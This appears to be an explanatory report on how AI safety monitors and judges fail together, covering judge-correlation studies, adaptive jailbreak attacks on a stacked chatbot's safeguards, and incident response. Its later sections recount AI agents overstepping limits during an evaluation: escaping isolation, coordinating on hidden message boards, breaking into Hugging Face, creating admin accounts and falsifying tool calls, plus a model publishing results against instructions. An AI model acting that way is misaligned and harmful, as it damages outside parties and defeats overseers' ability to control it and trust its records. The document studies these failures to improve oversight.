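Vendors usually report how accurate a check is on its own. Yang compared this with how many more harmful actions the check catches when added to three judges. The counts below are sums over the four ways to choose three judges from four, so one action can count up to four times. A "review" verdict counts as a miss.

| Added to three judges | Miss rate alone | Extra catches |
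|---|---|---|
| Rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rules with an extra set for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| A simpler list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rules and a fourth judge have almost the same miss rate, but the rules add about four times as many catches to a three-judge stack. The cloud rules cut the miss rate by a fifth but add no catches to the three-judge stacks, because every stack already caught the actions that the cloud rules newly catch. The simple list is nearly useless alone, but it catches a few actions that the judges miss.

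When "review" counts as a catch, the rules' lead over a fourth judge shrinks to 31 against 21, and 22 of the 31 come from the one stack without GPT-5.5, so the size of the lead is uncertain. The result for the cloud rules holds under both scorings, but it rests on fewer than 20 newly caught actions, nearly all from one group. It is enough to show that a better score alone doesn't guarantee a better stack. An operator choosing the next check should run the candidates on the cases the current stack misses.

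### Nine judges and about two votes

Many developers combine judges by majority vote. For such a panel, the number of independent votes it is worth is a more useful measure than the joint miss rate. Kohli (2026) studied this number in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the most common label as correct.

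A formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes in a panel of $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $r$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}.$$

With nine judges and $r = 0.391$, this is

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18.$$

As the panel adds similar judges, the number of independent judges it is equivalent to approaches a limit of $1/r$, or about 2.6.

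The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member on 71.8%. Kohli simulated independent judges with the same individual error rates at each level of difficulty, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. The nine real judges were all wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, so an operator shouldn't treat a unanimous verdict as nearly certain.

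Some of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so an "error" may be a reasonable reading that most people didn't share. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Changing the wording of the prompt made little difference, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.94. The larger uncertainty is whether these figures apply to safety checks, since judging sentences differs from judging an agent's actions.

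Kohli's and Yang's numbers also measure different things. In Yang's study, the errors of Haiku and Opus have a correlation of about 0.43, which makes the pair worth 1.4 independent votes by Kohli's formula and 1.3 independent checks by Yang's. Kohli's number describes how much averaging the verdicts reduces error, and Yang's describes how rarely both checks miss. Yang's is the relevant one for a stack that stops an action when any check flags it.

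### Judges from different vendors

Using judges from different companies did very little to reduce shared errors in Kohli's panel. Pairs from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. A panel of seven, with the best judge from each family, was worth 1.93 independent votes, less than the full panel of nine.

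Yang found the same for judges of agents' actions. A DeepSeek model paired with GPT-5.5 amounted to 1.26 equivalent checks, no better than two Claude models. The DeepSeek model paired with the rules amounted to 1.83. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise reports that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same provider, and that 73 other combinations of judges showed similar dependence.

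The overlap arises partly because models make the same mistakes, not just because they find the same questions hard. According to Kohli, a 2025 study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues found that models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also cites work by Goel and colleagues, in which the errors of more capable models were more alike. If that trend continues, better judges will miss fewer cases, but they will have a larger proportion of those misses in common.

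Using a different kind of model may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with "decision models", which grade work against a list of criteria faster and at lower cost. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. The data can't distinguish between possible causes such as shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human graders.

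Giving judges different evidence is a more promising approach. In an example from *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026), three strong models read the same invoice email before a payment, so one forged document can mislead all of them. If three cheap models each read a different source, the forgery misleads only one, and the other two can catch the fraud. The paper studies payment approval with twelve small models from four families, spread over three sources.

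The same reasoning supports separate checks on planning, memory and execution, as long as they use independent evidence. In the invoice theft, all three checks would rely on the tampered web page, which supplied the account number stored in memory and then used in the transfer. A call to the supplier or a register of approved accounts would provide a second source.

### Seven safeguards around a chatbot

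Unlike Yang's study, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) used an adaptive attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small chatbot model from 2023, and ran a program to search for wordings that would make the chatbot comply with 100 harmful requests. The safeguards are two text filters, two probes that read the model's internal activity, a guard model, a cautionary system prompt, and a method that queries the chatbot with several altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote.

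The program attacked each safeguard separately. For the 15 pairs without the guard model, the correlation between the requests that succeeded against one safeguard and against the other was between 0.49 and 0.65. No pair of safeguards was distinguishable from the average correlation of 0.62 between repeated runs of the attack on the chatbot with no safeguards. Much of the apparent dependence between safeguards arose because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. Accounting for this removed 71% of the average correlation between the 15 pairs.

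This result means that the experiment gives no basis for attributing the safeguards' shared failures to any similarity between them, but it doesn't mean that the safeguards are independent. Yang had a related problem, since difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the judges' overlap, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted misses. Yang also cites correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 from an earlier version of the safeguards study. Alotaibi and Ahmed have since found that some safeguards in that version could face the same search, which made them look more alike than they were.

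An attacker may get the same harmful request past two safeguards by wording it differently for each. In a deployed stack, however, both safeguards receive the same wording, and one may catch what the other misses. When one team ran seven safeguards on the same 800 prompts, four of them left the chatbot's answer unchanged on at least 770. Two of these four had failures with a correlation of 1 because neither ever acted. The team recognised this only because it had also run the prompts without any safeguards.

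Neither comparison predicts how well the assembled stack will do. The guard model provided most of the protection, so the team also tested the other six checks without it. Based on which requests had succeeded against each of the six separately, 47% should have got past all of them. When the program attacked the six together, 57% got through. The best single check of the six let through 65%, so stacking helped, but less than half as much as the separate tests predicted.

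The assembled stack of seven safeguards also refused more harmless prompts than expected. When the safeguards were tested separately, 60% of a set of harmless prompts were refused by at least one of them, but the stack refused 83%. No safeguard had refused the extra prompts alone. Some safeguards change the prompt or the answer, which affects what the others receive.

The guard model let through 3% of attacks by the search program. It let through 19% of attacks by a language model that rewrote its own requests, even though this attacker made about a thirtieth as many attempts. Any measure of how far checks fail together therefore applies only to the stack, attacker and target tested. The study covers single prompts to two small, older chatbots, not agents with memory or tools.

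### Shared weaknesses in alignment techniques

Methods for making AI systems safe in the first place may also fail together. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) assessed seven alignment techniques, most of them ways to train a model to behave as intended, against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. The conditions include sudden jumps in capability, models that pretend to be aligned, collusion between models, and dangerous generalisation from training to new situations.

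Dung and Mai judge that six of the seven techniques are vulnerable to dangerous generalisation. Training on feedback from another AI and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor have exactly the same six weaknesses, and training on human feedback shares five of them. Other combinations appear to share fewer weaknesses. In AI debate, two models argue in front of a judge, and in representation engineering, researchers adjust a model's internal representations. Dung and Mai identify dangerous generalisation as the only listed weakness that these two techniques clearly share.

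Dung and Mai's comparison of techniques is a conceptual analysis, which they call highly exploratory. Each entry is a judgement from the literature that a failure is possible, without an estimate of how often it happens. Two techniques with identical entries might therefore still fail in different cases. Parts of the analysis are also inconsistent. For iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, the table lists neither deception nor collusion as a weakness, but they write in the text that the technique may be prone to both. The approach is still useful before any data exist. An operator could list what would defeat each check on an agent, such as a missing source record or a planted text that persuades a language model, and look for causes that appear under more than one check.

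### Measuring dependence between planning, memory and execution checks

The same basic method would work for checks on different layers, but each test case has to be a whole course of action. In the invoice theft, the memory check could catch the theft on Monday and the execution check could catch it on Friday. A set of separate actions, like Yang's, would never test both checks on the same theft. Each case therefore needs the plan, the memory writes and retrievals, the tool calls and their results, and a label for the whole course of action that doesn't depend on any check's output.

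The checks should run in a test environment that records what they flag without blocking anything. If the memory check blocked the entry on Monday, the fraudulent transfer on Friday would not happen, and nobody would learn whether the execution check would have caught it. A check counts as catching a case if it flags any step before the harm is done.

The record should include every verdict and keep "allow", "review" and "no reply" separate so that the operator can score them in more than one way. It should also name the model that actually answered. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches of cases. In 36 of those, the only sign of the change was the model name in the log. Versions can differ a great deal, as Sonnet 5 missed 95 harmful actions in Yang's main test and Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a later run. The contrast between rules and judges was similar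 in both runs, but an operator who unknowingly mixed the two versions would get a miss rate that isn't accurate for either.

Suppose an operator runs three checks on 500 harmful cases. The planning check misses 200, the memory check 150 and the execution check 100, and all three miss the same 30. Independence predicts

$$500 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 = 12.$$

The measured joint miss rate is 6%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 8.5%. If the checks were independent, the predicted rate would be 2.4%, well below that interval. By Yang's formula, the three checks are equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones, with a floor of 1.3.

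The operator has to count the cases that all three checks miss, because comparing the checks in pairs doesn't reveal that number. If three checks each miss 10% of cases and every pair misses 1% together, each pair looks independent. But all three might miss the same 1%, or there might be no case that all three miss. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a general proof by Chen that correlations between pairs can't determine how often a group of models is wrong.

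The source of the cases matters as much as their number. If the operator collects harmful cases from past alerts, every case will be one that at least one check caught, so the joint miss rate in the set will be zero. Better sources are attacks that testers plant, complaints from outsiders (such as an unpaid supplier), and random samples of ordinary work that people review in full. The set also needs harmless cases, because an alert from several checks is weaker evidence of harm if their false alarms tend to occur together.

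As with the antivirus products, a test with no joint misses gives only an upper limit on the joint miss rate. If each of the three checks missed 5% of cases and their misses were independent, all three would miss the same case once in 8,000 cases on average. But a test of 500 cases with no joint misses would still be compatible with a true rate of 0.6%, nearly 50 times as high.

Finally, the operator should switch enforcement on and test the full stack of checks, using testers who know how it works and can change their approach after each failed attempt. The recorded verdicts can't show how an agent or an attacker would react to a block.

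## Joined monitoring in use: incidents, response time and human review

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a monitor, now in use inside the company, that judges a whole sequence of actions instead of one action at a time. The post concerns an internal model that can work on one problem for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model did things that OpenAI's tests hadn't anticipated. In one case it was told to share its results only on Slack, but it followed a benchmark's instructions and also published the results on GitHub. OpenAI paused access, added the monitor and other safeguards, and then restored limited access.

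The monitor reads the session's actions as they accumulate and looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects the record and may let the work continue. OpenAI holds all the records and joins them while the session runs. The post doesn't mention joining records from separate sessions, so the monitor might not connect a web page an agent reads on Monday with a payment it makes on Friday.

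To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed "a small set" of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. But OpenAI doesn't report the number of cases, the hit rate or the false-alarm rate, and the replays didn't always reproduce the original behaviour. OpenAI had also retrained the model to behave better, and doesn't say whether the replays used the retrained version. One of the misses was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to end. It timed out before it ran, so its low severity rating seems partly due to luck.

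OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. It made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has since tuned them to interrupt users less. Without error rates, outsiders can't judge whether the tuned version misses more than the first.

### The Hugging Face incident

On the day OpenAI published that post, its staff were linking a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, to another group of OpenAI's agents. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test and relied on isolating the agents from the internet and from each other.

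The isolation failed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research joined its investigation.

The monitor for long sessions probably wasn't running on these agents. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI writes that its monitoring of models' recorded reasoning had concentrated on internal coding work rather than on research workloads. Other records existed, and people joined them at different times:

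| Records | Holder | When joined | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network scanning and the evaluation behind it | OpenAI | After an alert on 27 June | The evaluation continued |
| A service outage and unauthorised administrator changes | OpenAI | 5 July | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| More than 17,000 events from the break-in | Hugging Face | By about 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unknown party |
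| Credentials, a server name and an account that both companies had found | Both | 20 July | OpenAI blocked the evaluation and told Hugging Face |
| Messages and transcripts of the agents | OpenAI | 29 July to 16 August, by METR | METR reconstructed how the agents worked together |

The 27 June alert came two weeks before the attack. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym agents that were using an internal software package service as a message board. They had connected the signals correctly, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board, or how much the communication mattered, when they dealt with the July outage. Agents had a new board running by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed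 several warnings and failed to act on them. A better correlator would not have helped much on 27 June, because responders had already found the link but had no rule requiring them to stop the evaluation.

Hugging Face, by contrast, had a detailed record of the attack but didn't know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* adds that Hugging Face rebuilt the attack's timeline with a model on its own hardware, because providers' guardrails couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Using its own hardware also kept logs containing stolen credentials from leaving the company.

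OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations almost by accident. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems led its staff to Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored with an outside service. When OpenAI asked about the credentials, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found OpenAI's server name and the same storage account in its own investigation. These exact matches linked the two companies' records, which shared no trace identifier. OpenAI went public five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

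### Agents as a group

METR started from the messages and traced them back to the agents that wrote and read them. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent, directly or through other agents. A monitor that reads one transcript at a time could detect that an agent was taking instructions from unfamiliar agents, but not that hundreds of others were working on the same target. To detect that, the correlator would need to combine signals across the group, for example from all agents that write to the same part of a shared service.

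Individual transcripts still contained plenty of evidence. METR found that agents recognised in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task. In preliminary tests, OpenAI later ran "auto-review", the model that reviews risky tool calls in its coding product, on some of the recorded runs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. The incident is therefore stronger evidence for running ordinary checks on every workload than for joining their signals. Joining the signals would mainly have shown the scale of the incident, which might have changed the decision on 27 June.

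Gaps in the records made joining them harder. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against exact times for 20 tool calls. Most transcripts also lacked some activity, partly because the agents' environments had been resetting. To measure the gaps, METR picked 100 messages at random and searched for the action that wrote each one. It estimates that its transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Any operator with a shared store could run the same test by sampling memory entries and looking for the write that produced each one.

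Agents had falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts. METR found only small, obvious experiments, though it couldn't rule out subtler ones. But OpenAI writes that no manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Both statements could be true if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they do.

There was far too much text for people to read, so METR delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that METR sometimes didn't notice for a while, such as leaving out a large amount of data. METR also couldn't rule out that they had misled it on purpose. Agents that run the same model as the ones they review may share their blind spots, and METR found that its analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they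 were reviewing.

METR's investigation didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards or response worked, so those parts of the account depend on OpenAI. METR also couldn't run the main model involved. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

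### Activity found late

OpenAI's investigation also uncovered earlier episodes. On 26 May, agents in unrelated research used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository and a small web application on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. Around that time, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but OpenAI doesn't report what the team did about it, or when the company discovered the activity on Hugging Face.

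After July, OpenAI searched the recorded reasoning from past training and evaluation runs, now knowing which behaviour to look for. In a training run that contributed to the main model, probing of off-limits infrastructure and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents had both become more frequent. These trends were in the records before the attack, but OpenAI found them only afterwards.

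Srikumar argues in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that constraints depend on predicting failures, and that monitoring exists for the failures one can't predict. Monitoring includes searching past activity for such failures, which works only if the operator has kept the logs, and many operators may have none. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society, found in *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* that today's agent frameworks don't consistently produce the records companies need.

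### What an alert can trigger

A correlator can respond to an alert by refusing a single tool call, which interrupts the least work, but the agent may then look for another way to do the same thing. The model in OpenAI's post often kept trying after it hit a restriction, whereas earlier models would have stopped and gone back to the user. If the alert is about a sequence of actions, pausing the whole task is safer, because refusing one call leaves the rest of the plan in place.

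Pausing one agent also does little when hundreds are cooperating. On 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and blocked all ExploitGym runs. It is now building tools to stop every evaluation of a given type at once.

If the alert points to a memory entry, the operator can quarantine it, which means that the agent can no longer retrieve the entry but investigators can still read it. Quarantine is easy to reverse, so it requires less evidence than deletion. In the invoice example, the correlator would quarantine M7, the entry with the false account number, and then follow the recorded links to everything that depended on it:

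| What depends on M7 | Response | Can the operator fully undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier profile with the account number | Rebuild the profile without M7 | Yes |
| A transfer scheduled for next week | Cancel it | Yes |
| A note that the invoice is paid | Correct it, because the supplier has no money yet | Yes |
| An email telling the supplier about the payment | Send a correction | No |
| A completed transfer | Ask the bank to recall it | Perhaps |

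The order matters because the agent may copy the number into new entries if it can still retrieve M7 during the clean-up. The operator should also hold payments to this supplier until someone confirms an account.

Restoring an old copy of the whole memory would be simpler, since it doesn't depend on complete links. But restoring a copy from before Monday would also erase every legitimate entry made since then, and it wouldn't recover any of the money.

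The Hugging Face incident shows how an incomplete clean-up can fail. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the shared package service and used it to regain administrator access. Deleting files also can't remove what a model has learned. OpenAI had trained the main model while the earlier message board existed, and that model's agents set up a new board soon after the rebuild. OpenAI eventually locked away the models. It reported that they were shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another version still running.

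There is little evidence on how well automatic repair works. *From Agent Traces to Trust* recommends quarantining contaminated evidence, invalidating old memories and rolling back unsafe changes, but none of the 25 benchmark entries it lists measures whether a system can do these things. Developers can use a standard test to measure how many attacks a check blocks, but they would have to build a new test to measure how much of the damage a system can undo.

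### Delay and reversibility

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published in September 2025, offers a way to decide which actions need a check before they happen. It defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or passes the case to a person. The need for it depends on how much is at stake, whether anyone can undo the action, and what the agent's design allows it to do. Financial transfers, deleted data and sent messages count as irreversible. Memory that lasts across sessions and a free choice of tools make subtle failures more likely.

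By these criteria, the invoice agent needs strong controls because it moves money and has persistent memory. The framework is based on expert judgement and illustrative examples, so it can be used to rank actions but not to set a threshold.

A rough calculation can. Let $p$ be the probability that an alert is correct, $r$ the chance that a reviewer then stops the harmful action, $L$ the loss if it goes ahead, and $u$ the share of that loss that nobody could recover afterwards. Holding the action for review is worthwhile if

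$$p\,r\,u\,L > C,$$

where $C$ is the average cost of a hold, including the reviewer's time, the delay and any honest payments refused by mistake.

Suppose 7.8% of alerts are correct, reviewers stop 90% of the harmful actions they receive, and a false payment of $10,000 would be 90% unrecoverable. The expected saving from a hold is

$$0.078 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 10{,}000 \approx \$632.$$

If a hold costs $50, the agent should wait. Anthropic's testers rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands. Even if reviewers stopped only that share of harmful payments, the hold would save about $96. A draft report could cause $500 of damage, but nearly all of it is reversible, so a hold would save less than a dollar, and the operator can check the draft later.

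The check before an action has to be fast. Copilot Studio, for example, waits only a second for a reply. Looking up where an account number came from can fit into that time, but having a language model review a week's records probably can't. Slower analysis can run afterwards and look for whatever the quick check missed. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) similarly treats after-the-fact auditing and real-time monitoring as separate kinds of oversight, alongside steering the agent as it works.

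The timestamps in OpenAI's report show how much agents can do before anyone responds. At 04:38 on 11 July, one of Hugging Face's servers first disclosed internal data to an agent. Credentials from Hugging Face were on the message board 26 minutes later. Agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's machines at 16:07. A response within an hour would have been too late to keep the credentials from spreading, but early enough to prevent the takeover that followed. On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the alert at OpenAI and the first steps to stop the evaluation. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets and created an administrator account.

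OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, the evaluation continued by default because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers.

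OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI developed the current system after studying this incident, and it doesn't report how many false alarms the system produces. An earlier page would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

### How many alerts people can review

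Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, one in 1,000 of them harmful, and holds a session for review if at least two of three checks flag it. At a false-alarm rate of 0.30%, reviewers receive about 300 false alarms and about 26 real ones a day. If each review takes ten minutes, that takes 54 hours of work a day, or nearly seven people working eight hours without a break.

Seven people wouldn't be enough, because alerts don't arrive evenly. A standard queueing model, in which alerts arrive at random and some reviews take longer than others, gives these average waits once the queue has settled:

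| Reviewers on duty | Share of time busy | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97% | 44 minutes |
| 8 | 85% | 5 minutes |
| 9 | 75% | 1.5 minutes |

The ninth reviewer's spare time keeps waits short, so managers should expect longer waits if they cut that position because the reviewer seems idle for a quarter of the day. Real alerts probably cluster more than they do in the model.

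Partnership on AI warns that poorly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm users and operators. With these numbers, a tired reviewer who approved everything would be right 92% of the time and would rarely see a sign of a mistake. Anthropic's test doesn't measure fatigue, because each tester received only one dangerous command, so reviewers late in a shift could do worse than those testers. An operator can check for this by mixing known harmful cases into the queue and comparing the number caught in the first and last hours of a shift.

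The person who started the task may also be a poor reviewer, because they usually want it finished. OpenAI's monitor for long sessions leaves the decision to that person. This works for small misunderstandings about what the user wanted, but a payment to a new account is better reviewed by someone with no stake in finishing the task.

The most effective way to reduce reviewers' workload is to hold fewer kinds of action. If only 5% of sessions make a payment or take another irreversible action, and their false-alarm rate is the same, holding only those sessions cuts the false alarms that need immediate review from 300 a day to about 15. Reviewers can then spend half an hour on each and call the supplier. They can check the other alerts later, starting with the most suspicious.

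A strict deadline makes staffing more important. If the company copied OpenAI's 30-minute rule but kept only seven reviewers for all 326 daily alerts, the reviewers would miss the deadline on more than half of them. The rule would then pause the sessions with overdue alerts, and more than nine in ten of those sessions would be harmless.
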